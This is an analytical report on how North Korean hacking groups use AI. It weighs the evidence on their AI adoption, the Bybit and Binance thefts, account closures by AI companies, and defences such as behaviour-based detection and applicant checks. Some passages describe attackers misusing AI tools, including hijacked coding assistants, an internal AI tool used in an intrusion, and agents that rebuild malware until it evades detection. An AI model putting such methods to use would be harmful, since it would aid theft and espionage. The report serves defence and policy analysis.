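The scale describes the groups at one moment, so it can't show by itself that AI use is increasing. To show a trend, Microsoft would have to rate the same groups again by the same criteria. The names "expanding" and "accelerating" suggest growth, but they are labels for a level of use. The stages only rank the groups, so they don't show how much more Jade Sleet uses AI than Onyx Sleet, or whether the stages are evenly spaced.

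The ranking follows the groups' aims fairly closely. The three groups at the top mainly make money, while Kimsuky, at the bottom, mainly spies. This fits Microsoft's observation in March that AI's effect is especially visible in operations meant to raise revenue, where greater efficiency directly increases scale. A spy who wants one ministry's plans gains much less from reaching more people. Sapphire Sleet is an exception because it steals money but is only in the second-highest stage.

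### What Kimsuky's low rating means for the warning

The August warning was about North Korean hackers in general, but its evidence came from Kimsuky, which Microsoft later ranked lowest of eight groups for AI use. If Microsoft is right, other North Korean groups were using AI more than Kimsuky was, and readers who took Kimsuky's beginners' tutorials as typical would have underestimated those groups.

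The other groups also won't necessarily follow Kimsuky's path. The warning drew attention to models on Kimsuky's own servers, but the published evidence about the top three groups mostly concerns fake companies, job applications and malware. A group can do this work with hosted services and ordinary coding assistants.

Microsoft may have rated Kimsuky too low, because it can't see what the group does with local models on a private server. Microsoft could have read Genians' report before publishing its own, but nobody can tell from a folder of installers how often the group used them.

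Genians thought Kimsuky was still researching and learning, which sounds like Microsoft's "emerging" stage, but Microsoft placed the group one stage higher. The two assessments are probably compatible, because Genians was describing Kimsuky's attempts to build AI into its own tools. The group had been using chatbots for simpler work since at least early 2024, and it had made decoy documents with a coding agent by the time Microsoft published its ratings.

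Kimsuky was the first North Korean group that Microsoft and OpenAI publicly identified as using language models. More than two and a half years later, it was last in Microsoft's ranking, so an early disclosure is weak evidence of which group will use the technology most effectively.

### Why the number of reports is a poor measure

In the four weeks after Microsoft's October report, Google described how MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE had misused its victims' coding assistants, and Microsoft published more about ARTEX. Anyone who counts such reports will see a steep rise since 2024. But the number of reports depends on several things besides how much the hackers use AI:

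reports = attacks × share that use AI × share of those in which analysts notice it and publish

Suppose that a group carries out 100 attacks a year and uses AI in 20 of them. In 2024 analysts notice and report a tenth of these cases, or two. By 2026 they have learned what to look for and report half, or ten. The number of reports has grown fivefold, although the group uses AI exactly as much as before. (These numbers are invented.)

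Analysts certainly look harder for signs of AI use now than they did in 2023, when few of them would have checked a decoy's metadata for the name of an AI tool or treated emoji in a program as a clue that AI had helped write it.

Analysts could also miss a real increase. If the group doubled its AI-assisted attacks to 40 but learned to delete the emoji and placeholders, analysts might notice only one case in 20. They would again report two cases, and the threat would seem unchanged since 2024. Local models also hide AI use, because AI companies can't report requests they never receive.

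Commercial interests affect what companies publish. Genians, Microsoft and Expel all sell security products or services, and a new kind of threat attracts customers. AI companies have some reason to make the problem look smaller, as OpenAI did when it described HexagonalRodent's use of ChatGPT as limited. Estimating how common AI use is requires reports that also count the attacks in which no AI was found, for example 45 out of 50 examined, but security companies have little reason to publish them.

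News coverage increases the number of reports without adding evidence. Seoul Shinmun's *北 해킹 조직, AI로 몇 분만에 한국 겨냥 피싱 수십개 제작* (2026) covered Microsoft's October findings the next day, as did many other outlets. All of these stories rest on one company's analysis.

Despite these problems, the hackers' use of AI has very likely grown. Programmers and office workers everywhere use it far more than they did in early 2024, and North Korean hackers spend much of their time programming and writing. The kinds of tools they use have also changed, and that evidence doesn't depend on how many reports there are. Claims about how fast their use has grown, or what share of their attacks now involves AI, are doubtful.

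### What is the state itself investing?

North Korea doesn't publish what it spends on AI, so outsiders rely on research papers, state media and anonymous sources. The most relevant claim comes from Daily NK, a Seoul-based news site with sources inside North Korea. In March 2025 it reported that the Reconnaissance General Bureau had set up Research Center 227 to develop hacking technology, including AI-based methods of stealing information. It said the centre would have about 90 staff.

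The report is plausible, because the Bureau already runs most of the hacking groups. But it comes from an anonymous source, and outsiders can't inspect the centre. The August findings don't suggest that the centre had helped the Kimsuky operators on that server much. They were saving public introductions to machine learning and asking ChatGPT elementary questions, and a centre with 90 specialists could have given them better material. The centre may serve other teams, or share its work with very few people.

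There is more evidence of academic research. Kim Il Sung University, North Korea's leading university, has an AI institute, and in February 2025 the state broadcaster Voice of Korea showed researchers there learning to use ChatGPT. In a 2024 survey of North Korean AI research for the website 38 North, Hyuk Kim found work on war games and nuclear reactor safety, and collaboration with scholars abroad, including in China. In September 2025 Kim Jong Un called AI a top priority for the country's military drones.

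All this shows that the leadership takes AI seriously, but the link to hacking is indirect. Universities train people who may later join a hacking unit, and the state selects future hackers early and teaches them at specialised institutions such as Moranbong College in Pyongyang, according to EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

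So far the hackers seem to have relied very little on AI developed in North Korea. The tools investigators have named, such as ChatGPT, Cursor, opencode and ARTEX, all came from abroad. Hackers can use them without a national research programme, and North Korea would struggle to buy enough advanced chips to train a competing model. Domestic research could matter more for adapting open-weight models, which is cheaper than training one from scratch.

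### What would "more successful" mean?

An attack can succeed more often, a group can reach more victims, or it can steal more money. AI may affect these differently.

Suppose a team of fake recruiters writes 1,000 messages a month by hand and infects ten people, a success rate of 1%. With AI it sends 5,000 slightly worse messages and infects 30 people, or 0.6%. Each message is now less likely to work, but the team has three times as many victims. Both "AI makes the attacks less successful" and "AI makes the hackers more successful" would be true. (These numbers are invented too.)

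Hardly any real data of this kind exist for North Korean groups. The published experiments measure clicks on phishing emails, and HexagonalRodent's leaked database covers infected systems, not the applicants who ignored the recruiters or noticed the malware. A security company may know how many attacks it blocked, but it doesn't see attacks on non-customers.

Espionage is even harder to measure. A cryptocurrency theft appears on a public blockchain within minutes, but a government may not know that its documents have been stolen, and if it finds out, it has good reason to stay quiet. So there are no public figures that could show whether Kimsuky has become better at spying.

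The remaining measure is the amount of cryptocurrency stolen, which is the one most people use. The totals for 2025 and 2026 are records, but two thefts account for most of the money, so examining what those two depended on is more useful than comparing totals.

### How the thieves robbed Bybit and Binance

Bybit kept the coins it lost in February 2025 in a wallet that required several staff members to approve each payment. They did this with software from a company called Safe. Hackers took over a Safe developer's laptop on 4 February and used that access to change the code that Safe's website sent to Bybit. On 21 February, Bybit's staff approved what looked on their screens like a routine transfer, but their approval gave the hackers control of the wallet.

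The thieves' most important deception was a false screen, which they made with a small amount of code. It didn't require a fluent e-mail or an artificial face. Safe did not report any use of AI by the attackers in its published findings. They may have used it earlier, for example to write to the developer, but no public evidence shows that they did or needed to.

More is known about AI's role in the Binance theft of October 2026, although the AI tool involved was Binance's own. The exchange says the hackers used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of its internal AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). These helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on Binance's wallets (EconoTimes, 2026, *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign*).

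This gives AI a documented part in the largest theft on record, though a different part from the one the August warning described. Companies connect internal AI tools to their documents, code and computers so that staff can work faster, and an intruder who gains control of such a tool may get the same help. The security lesson concerns what a company lets its own AI tools access. To show that the hackers' use of AI made the theft possible, investigators would need evidence of which models the hackers used and what they could not have done without them.

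The hackers may well have used AI to set up the fake interview. Microsoft says Jade Sleet, which the FBI blames for the theft, used generative AI when it posed as three companies in June. Binance describes an intrusion that lasted months, so the dates could fit. But Jade Sleet often poses as a recruiter, and the June campaign may have been unrelated to Binance.

Fake recruitment also worked before the hackers had modern chatbots. In March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, North Korean hackers stole more than $600 million from Ronin, a network that served the online game Axie Infinity. The Block reported that the theft began with a fake job offer to an engineer, who opened a document containing spyware.

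The speed of the Binance theft isn't evidence that the hackers used AI. They moved about $6.3 billion in roughly 20 minutes, according to *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (Sabin, 2026), but an ordinary script can empty a wallet that fast once thieves control it. Gaining control took much longer. At Bybit, 17 days passed between the compromise of the developer's laptop and the theft, and at Binance it took months. This suggests that AI had not turned a major exchange into a quick target, though not that the hackers had become slower, since Binance may have been better defended. Sabin treats the theft as the latest achievement of hackers with years of practice, and that experience is enough to explain most of what is known about it.

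Some investigators think AI played a larger part. Nick Carlsen of TRM Labs told Bloomberg that techniques in the group's recent operations pointed to extensive use of AI. Carlsen investigates these thefts and may have seen unpublished evidence, but EconoTimes doesn't identify the techniques, so outsiders can't judge his claim.

Jade Sleet's history is another reason for doubt. The group was already skilled enough to steal nearly $1.5 billion from Bybit in February 2025, more than a year before Schlomer described it as unlikely to be an early user of AI. The larger amount it stole in 2026 also reflects how much Binance held, and companies froze more than 40% of the stolen money.

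### How much money comes from the AI-heavy campaigns?

HexagonalRodent, the best-documented user of AI among the thieves, recorded wallets holding at most $12 million in the first quarter of 2026. Even if it had emptied all of them and done the same every quarter, it would have made at most $48 million in a year. That is about 2% of what Chainalysis says North Korea stole in 2025, and less than 1% of the amount taken in the Binance theft.

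Many of HexagonalRodent's victims were people looking for work, and some may have lost most of their savings. The related WaterPlum campaign infected at least 30,000 devices, so AI probably affects the number of victims more than the total stolen.

Hackers can also make far more than WaterPlum did without using AI heavily, as the FaceStealer scheme showed.

### Does AI add speed or new ability?

IntelFusions sums up Microsoft's October findings as old goals "executed far faster". On this view, AI lets North Korean hackers produce more lures, fake companies and versions of their malware, but they attack in much the same ways as before. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre took a similar view of AI-assisted attacks in general on 24 November 2026. According to CyberScoop, it reported a marked rise since September but thought the attacks were only faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that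 good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

Other analysts worry more about AI helping less skilled hackers, as Hutchins did after studying HexagonalRodent. Edaily's *北 해킹조직, 악성코드 제작에도 AI 활용…사이버 공격 고도화 우려* (2026) reported concern that AI would let North Korea carry out sophisticated attacks with few people. Park Seong-su, a researcher at the security company Zscaler, told Bloomberg that AI can reduce both the expertise and the time an operation requires.

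The disagreement is about what the hackers could have done without AI, given more time. AI only saved Kimsuky time in making its decoy documents. An operator who knows no Rust, however, could not have written a Rust program in a few days without AI, or perhaps at all. But AI can give an individual a new ability without giving the state one, because a state agency has thousands of hackers to choose from and could have given the job to someone who knew Rust.

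Bloomberg reported an expert estimate that TraderTraitor, which Microsoft calls Jade Sleet, may have only about a dozen members. A team that small can't have a specialist in every programming language and every kind of business software, so an AI model with broad but shallow knowledge could be more useful to it than to a large organisation. However, the estimate comes from outsiders, and a small team can borrow specialists from other units.

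By speeding up the work, AI can also make attacks worthwhile that weren't before. WaterPlum made about $360 from each infected device. As an example with otherwise invented numbers, suppose that one in 200 approaches leads to an infection, and that each approach takes half an hour by hand. The hackers would earn $3.60 an hour, which is hardly worth a trained programmer's time. If AI cuts the work to three minutes and the same share of approaches succeeds, they earn $36 an hour.

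Speed can directly raise the success rate of technical break-ins. If a company takes three days to fix a newly published flaw, hackers who need five days to exploit it will fail, but if AI lets them do it in one day, the same technique will succeed. Microsoft (2026) argues in its annual *Digital Defense Report* that AI has compressed the security cycle "from days to minutes". Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws sooner, so attackers gain only where they speed up more than their targets do.

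ARTEX is the best test of whether known methods become more dangerous when AI carries them out. According to Greig (2026), in *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex*, The New York Times and Nextgov reported in November 2026 that hackers had allegedly used the tool in attacks on the CIA and two other American intelligence bodies. If the reports are right, faster use of familiar techniques can threaten organisations that should have good security. But Greig doesn't link these attacks to North Korea, and Microsoft has not published how well the tool worked for Onyx Sleet or Pearl Sleet.

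The evidence on North Korea fits the speed-and-scale view better. Nearly every documented use of AI replaces work its hackers already did, and the largest thefts still began with access to one engineer or developer. Hutchins's concern applies most to small teams that attack individuals, because weak operators can make money that way without breaching a well-defended company.

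## What can AI companies and defenders do?

AI has mostly made familiar attacks faster and cheaper, so most of the useful defences are familiar too. The main new defence is for AI companies to close the hackers' accounts and warn others about what they were doing.

### What an AI company can see

A company that hosts a model usually has a customer's e-mail address, some payment details and the IP address each request comes from. It can also see when the requests arrive and what they contain.

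OpenAI blocks access from North Korea, but this stops few hackers, because many work from China or Russia and hide their location with a VPN. Companies can learn more from patterns across several accounts. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote mostly in Korean and kept hours that fitted the time zones of China and Korea. Many of the accounts were active in the same short periods, and each kept to one kind of task, such as setting up a VPN on a Windows server. This suggests a team that divided up its work, or a few people who didn't want any single account to look suspicious.

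The users also drafted phishing e-mails about cryptocurrency and worked on scripts to extract saved passwords from browsers. OpenAI closed the accounts but said it couldn't independently confirm that the users were North Korean. Their activity overlapped with a campaign that the security firm Trellix described, in which hackers phished diplomatic missions and used GitHub to control their malware, as Kimsuky later did in Operation GitPower. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in the campaign Trellix described.

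### What the companies have done

In February 2025, OpenAI closed accounts whose users behaved like Kimsuky, and others possibly linked to Sapphire Sleet, after a tip from another company. According to OpenAI's *Cyber threat actors* (2025), one user who wanted help with Mac software revealed the web addresses where the hackers stored programs that security companies apparently didn't know about. OpenAI submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several antivirus products now detect the programs. This is the clearest published benefit of monitoring hackers' accounts, because it also protects people who have never used ChatGPT.

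The same month, OpenAI (2025) reported closing accounts that resembled those of the remote IT workers. By June it had found a more organised version of the scheme, which it described in *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025). The main operators tried to automate their résumés and used ChatGPT to write adverts for contractors. Some of the contractors were apparently in Africa and posed as applicants. They also used ChatGPT, sometimes to write messages asking the operators about pay.

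OpenAI argued that the workers had exposed themselves by using AI at every step, since the company could see the whole process and share what it learned. This exposure hurts the workers only if the company recognises their accounts.

Anthropic has also closed IT workers' accounts. Anthropic (2025) gives a breakdown of what they used Claude for:

| Activity | Share of use |
|---|---|
| Building the visible parts of websites and apps | 61% |
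| Other programming and scripting | 26% |
| Preparing for interviews | 10% |
| Programming servers | 3% |

Anthropic says about 80% of the workers' Claude use was consistent with already having a job. It concludes that they couldn't write code or communicate professionally without Claude, and its simulated examples include questions about how to use Outlook and what a smiley meant. If Anthropic is right, workers who lose their accounts could also lose their jobs.

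However, this conclusion is probably too strong. Microsoft calls the workers highly skilled, and Anthropic sees only the questions people ask, not the work they do without help. Even a worker who depends on AI can switch to another company's model, and open-weight models are also good at building websites.

Closing accounts early can prevent misuse altogether. On 22 October 2024, hackers from the Contagious Interview campaign created four accounts with Anthropic. Its automated system closed two of them immediately, and the hackers abandoned the others without sending a request. The hackers had used internet addresses and domains that appeared in earlier reports by Google and the security firm Silent Push, so those companies' research helped Anthropic act. The hackers continued their campaign and developed new malware.

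Google has reported similar misuse of its model, Gemini. In January 2025 it said North Koreans had used Gemini to research targets and draft cover letters. In November 2025 it described a group that had asked Gemini where cryptocurrency wallet programs store their data, and said it had disabled the group's account.

None of these companies has published the total number of North Korean accounts it has closed. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* gives a figure of more than 40 networks, but this covers OpenAI's work against misuse from every country since 2024.

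### How Cursor and OpenAI responded to Expel

Cursor replied within one working day after Expel reported that HexagonalRodent was using Cursor's coding assistant. It blocked the user and the internet addresses involved, and contacted other companies whose models it offers. Contacting them matters because a request made in Cursor may go to another company's model, and neither company necessarily sees everything the hacker does.

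OpenAI said a small number of accounts had asked about subjects with both legitimate and harmful uses. It said its models had refused the more openly malicious requests or steered the users towards safer answers. It found that the hackers had gained no new capabilities. In the statement Hutchins published, OpenAI didn't say whether it had closed the accounts. The web-design service Anima also helped him investigate how the hackers had used its product.

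### What the companies miss

AI companies can't see requests to local models. The newsletter cyberwarrior76 says Kimsuky has "engineered away" the audit trail behind most of what researchers know about hackers' use of AI. This is an exaggeration, because Kimsuky's operators also used ChatGPT, but it could become true if local models improve enough.

False identities are a more immediate problem. A worker who remotely controls a laptop in Arizona appears to be in Arizona, and a contractor in Africa who writes in English shows none of the usual signs of a Korean operator. Hackers can also use a real customer's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals, not North Koreans, who hacked a company, stole its key for an AI service and used the key for about three weeks. This would look to the AI provider at first like a sudden change in a legitimate customer's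 behaviour.

Many of a hacker's requests look harmless by themselves, so an AI company has to judge the account as a whole. If the hacker uses several models, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says some attackers do, each company may see too little to become suspicious.

Hackers who lose an account can also open another. OpenAI first announced that it had closed North Korean accounts in February 2024, but the logs that Genians published in August 2026 show an operator pasting a question into ChatGPT. Genians doesn't say when the operator asked it, but related material comes from a campaign that Fortinet disclosed in April 2026, so it was probably after several rounds of closures. Closing accounts delays hackers and sometimes exposes their plans, but it doesn't keep a determined group out.

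### Why watch what programs do?

Genians argues that defenders should rely less on how convincing a document looks and more on behaviour-based detection, which spots attacks by what programs do on a machine. AI can correct a decoy's grammar, but the malware still has to start, install itself and contact the attackers. In GitPower, a shortcut starts PowerShell, a script creates a scheduled task, and the computer contacts GitHub every half hour.

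Each of these events can be innocent, so security software has to consider them together. Suppose that an office has 1,000 computers and that the events occur innocently at these rates (all the numbers in this example are invented):

| Event | Chance per computer per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut from a ZIP archive starts PowerShell | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| A script creates a scheduled task | 1 in 100 | 10 |
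| A script contacts GitHub | 1 in 50 | 20 |

An analyst who received an alarm for every event would get 31 false ones a day and might soon start ignoring them. The software could instead raise an alarm only when all three happen on the same computer. If the events were independent, the chance of this happening innocently would be:

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/50 = 1/5,000,000 per computer per day

The whole office would then have one false alarm every 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years. If a real attack happens every 100 days and always produces all three events, about 98% of alarms would be real.

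But the events aren't independent, because one honest program can cause all three. For example, the IT department might send out a ZIP archive with a shortcut that runs a set-up script, and the script might schedule updates and download them from GitHub. Suppose that a script started innocently from a shortcut creates a task one time in five, and that a quarter of those scripts also contact GitHub:

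1/1,000 × 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20,000 per computer per day

The office now has a false alarm every 20 days. Over 100 days it gets five false alarms and one real one, so only about 17% of alarms are real. This is still much better than 31 false alarms a day, but an analyst who believed the 98% figure would shut down five healthy computers for every infected one.

Defenders can improve these odds by also looking for signs that are rare in legitimate programs. In one GitPower attack, the hackers put about 300 spaces before their script to hide it from the shortcut's properties window. Other malware files were named like pictures but weren't in a picture format. Genians also recommends looking for access to GitHub with credentials unrelated to the organisation's work. The software should check that one event caused the next, since three unrelated programs on the same computer are much less suspicious.

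### How good is the evidence for this approach?

Genians sells the kind of product it recommends, but doesn't say how many attacks the product misses or how many false alarms it raises. Its demonstration on the GitPower malware proves little, because an attack it has already studied is easier to detect than a new one. The general argument is sound, but it isn't evidence that this product works better than its competitors.

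Behaviour-based detection can miss malware that looks like a developer's normal work, as HexagonalRodent's did. Leading products caught it only after they had the addresses of the hackers' servers, so lists of known addresses and files remain useful, even though hackers can replace both.

AI may make such lists go out of date faster. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a Russian espionage group had used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware. If they did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until they no longer detected it. This is another reason not to rely on known files alone. Behaviour-based products are harder to evade because the malware still has to carry out the attack, but attackers could still evade them by testing their malware in the same way.

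Organisations can also block the first step of the attack by having their mail systems reject ZIP archives that contain Windows shortcuts. Honest senders rarely need to e-mail these, so the rule would cause little inconvenience. It would have stopped the e-mailed GitPower archives however good the decoy was, though hackers could respond by sending a link or another type of file.

### Checking job applicants

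Security software is less useful against a fake employee, because the employer has given that person a password. Microsoft recommends several checks before hiring:

- Make sure the applicant's phone number and online profiles don't also belong to someone else.
- Compare names, dates and addresses across the application, and speak to references by phone or video.
- See the applicant on camera more than once, and ask them to hold their identity document up to the camera.
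- Ask for notarised proof of identity, and keep recordings of the interviews.
- Take extra care with workers from staffing companies, which Microsoft considers the scheme's easiest way in.

There is good evidence for checking phone numbers and profiles, because investigators have repeatedly found the workers reusing names and photographs. AI can produce a new portrait for each application, but only if the worker makes the effort to generate one.

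Camera checks catch applicants who can't or won't appear, but a worker whose own face is in the stolen document will pass. OpenAI also found suspected workers researching ways to feed other video into a live call. Microsoft suggests looking for faces that distort during fast movement or when something passes in front of them, and for lips that lag slightly behind the voice, though these signs will become rarer as the software improves.

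In-person identity checks are harder to fake, but the workers sometimes pay people to attend for them. Employers can counter this by comparing the person who attended with the recorded interviews and with whoever later appears in meetings. No published trial shows how many fake workers any of these checks catches or how many honest applicants it turns away.

A warning sign should lead to another check, not an automatic rejection. Suppose that five of 1,000 applicants are fake, and that camera trouble affects 60% of fake applicants and 5% of honest ones. The employer will see camera trouble from three fake applicants and about 50 honest ones. (These numbers are invented too.)

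Employers should keep checking workers after hiring them. Warning signs include a laptop that suddenly signs in from China, remote-control software installed as soon as the laptop arrives, and one phone approving logins for several supposed employees. Microsoft feeds these weak signs into a machine-learning system, and its analysts review the results before warning a customer. Agarwal and Jamodkar report that customers disabled contractors' accounts after these warnings, so the method has caught people, but they don't say how many warnings were wrong.

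An employer who finds a fake worker also has to end that person's open sessions, because these can remain valid after a password change. Microsoft advises limiting the investigation to a small group at first, since the worker may have accomplices in the company.

### Checking recruiters

Job applicants need to check employers too. They can contact the company through an address they found themselves, and run a coding test only on a separate computer or virtual machine that holds no passwords or cryptocurrency wallets. Turning off the code editor's automatic tasks isn't enough, because HexagonalRodent hid a second copy of its malware in the code itself.

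Several applicants exposed HexagonalRodent's fake recruiters by asking an AI model to inspect the test first, which is some evidence that this precaution can help. But the hackers then began checking their own code with AI models, so a clean result doesn't prove that the code is safe.

The best protection for cryptocurrency is to keep the private key on a separate hardware device, as many of HexagonalRodent's victims did. But this won't help people who are tricked into approving a theft, as Bybit's staff were.

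### Safer ways to sign in

Microsoft's October advice, as summarised by IntelFusions, includes blocking "device code flow" wherever possible. This sign-in method is for devices without a convenient keyboard, such as televisions. The device displays a short code, which the user enters on a phone or computer to give the device access.

An attacker can start this process on their own device and persuade someone else to enter the code. The victim signs in on Microsoft's real page, so there is no false web address to notice. The victim may also complete the usual second security check. The attacker's device then gets access without the attacker learning the password.

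Anthropic found that the Russian group had used this method in a campaign that took e-mail from at least eight organisations. IntelFusions doesn't give an example of North Korean hackers using it, but blocking device code flow is still a sensible precaution, because most office workers never need it and an organisation can make exceptions for devices that do.

Passkeys work only on the website where the user registered them, so an imitation government site like those in the 2025 leak can't capture a reusable password. But they don't reliably stop device code phishing, because the victim signs in on the genuine site, and they don't stop a fake employee with a real account.

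### What can governments do?

More sanctions are unlikely to deter North Korea itself. Hutchins points out that it is already so heavily sanctioned that it has little more to lose, and he cites an estimate that cybercrime earns it the equivalent of 3–7% of its economic output. Sanctions are more useful against the people and companies it depends on, because banks and cryptocurrency businesses that want to keep operating in the United States have good reason to avoid anyone on the Treasury's sanctions list.

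Prosecutors can reach helpers in the United States more easily than hackers in Pyongyang. DomainTools' *From Laptops to Laundromats* describes a helper who hosted laptops and opened bank accounts for fake companies, so arresting someone like this can interrupt many jobs at once. But Hutchins expects economic hardship to make more people willing to host laptops without asking questions, so the workers may find new helpers. Prosecutions have shut down individual laptop farms, but no public figures show that the workers' total earnings have fallen as a result.

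Governments can also warn potential victims. In January 2025 the United States, South Korea and Japan jointly blamed North Korea for several cryptocurrency thefts, including one of $308 million from the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin. In a joint statement in August 2025, they noted that the IT workers used AI to hide their identities and warned employers of possible legal consequences. The September 2026 advisory on WaterPlum came from a different group of countries, which included Australia and Germany but not South Korea.

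These warnings can help employers who don't follow security news, and they make it harder for a company to say it didn't know about the risk. Nobody knows whether the warnings reduce attacks. North Korea went on to steal record amounts in both 2025 and 2026, but it might have stolen more without them.

### Should governments restrict open-weight models?

The main argument for restricting open-weight models is that a developer who releases one permanently gives up most of its safeguards. The risk grows as the models improve, since a hacker with enough hardware could privately run a model like GLM-5.3, which can turn security fixes into working attacks. If developers released their most capable models later, defenders would have more time to use hosted models to find and fix flaws.

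However, American or South Korean restrictions on open-weight models would do little unless China adopted them too, because the strongest of these models come from Chinese companies. Restrictions also can't remove the copies that hackers already have. They would hurt honest users as well, including hospitals and ministries that can't send confidential files to an outside company, and security researchers who want to analyse malware without sharing it.

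In July 2024 an agency of the US Commerce Department advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them yet, because it found too little evidence either way. The models available then were much weaker at hacking, so the advice doesn't settle whether to restrict today's models.

North Korea's record so far doesn't strongly support a ban. Its best-documented uses of AI involved hosted services such as ChatGPT and Cursor, and Genians found no proof that Kimsuky had used its local models in an attack. Two narrower measures would burden honest users less. Developers could test a model's hacking ability before releasing it and delay the release if the results were alarming. Companies that rent out computing power or host open-weight models could check who their largest customers are. These checks wouldn't affect a small model run on a gaming card, but they would make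 it harder for a group without its own data-centre chips to use the largest models unnoticed.
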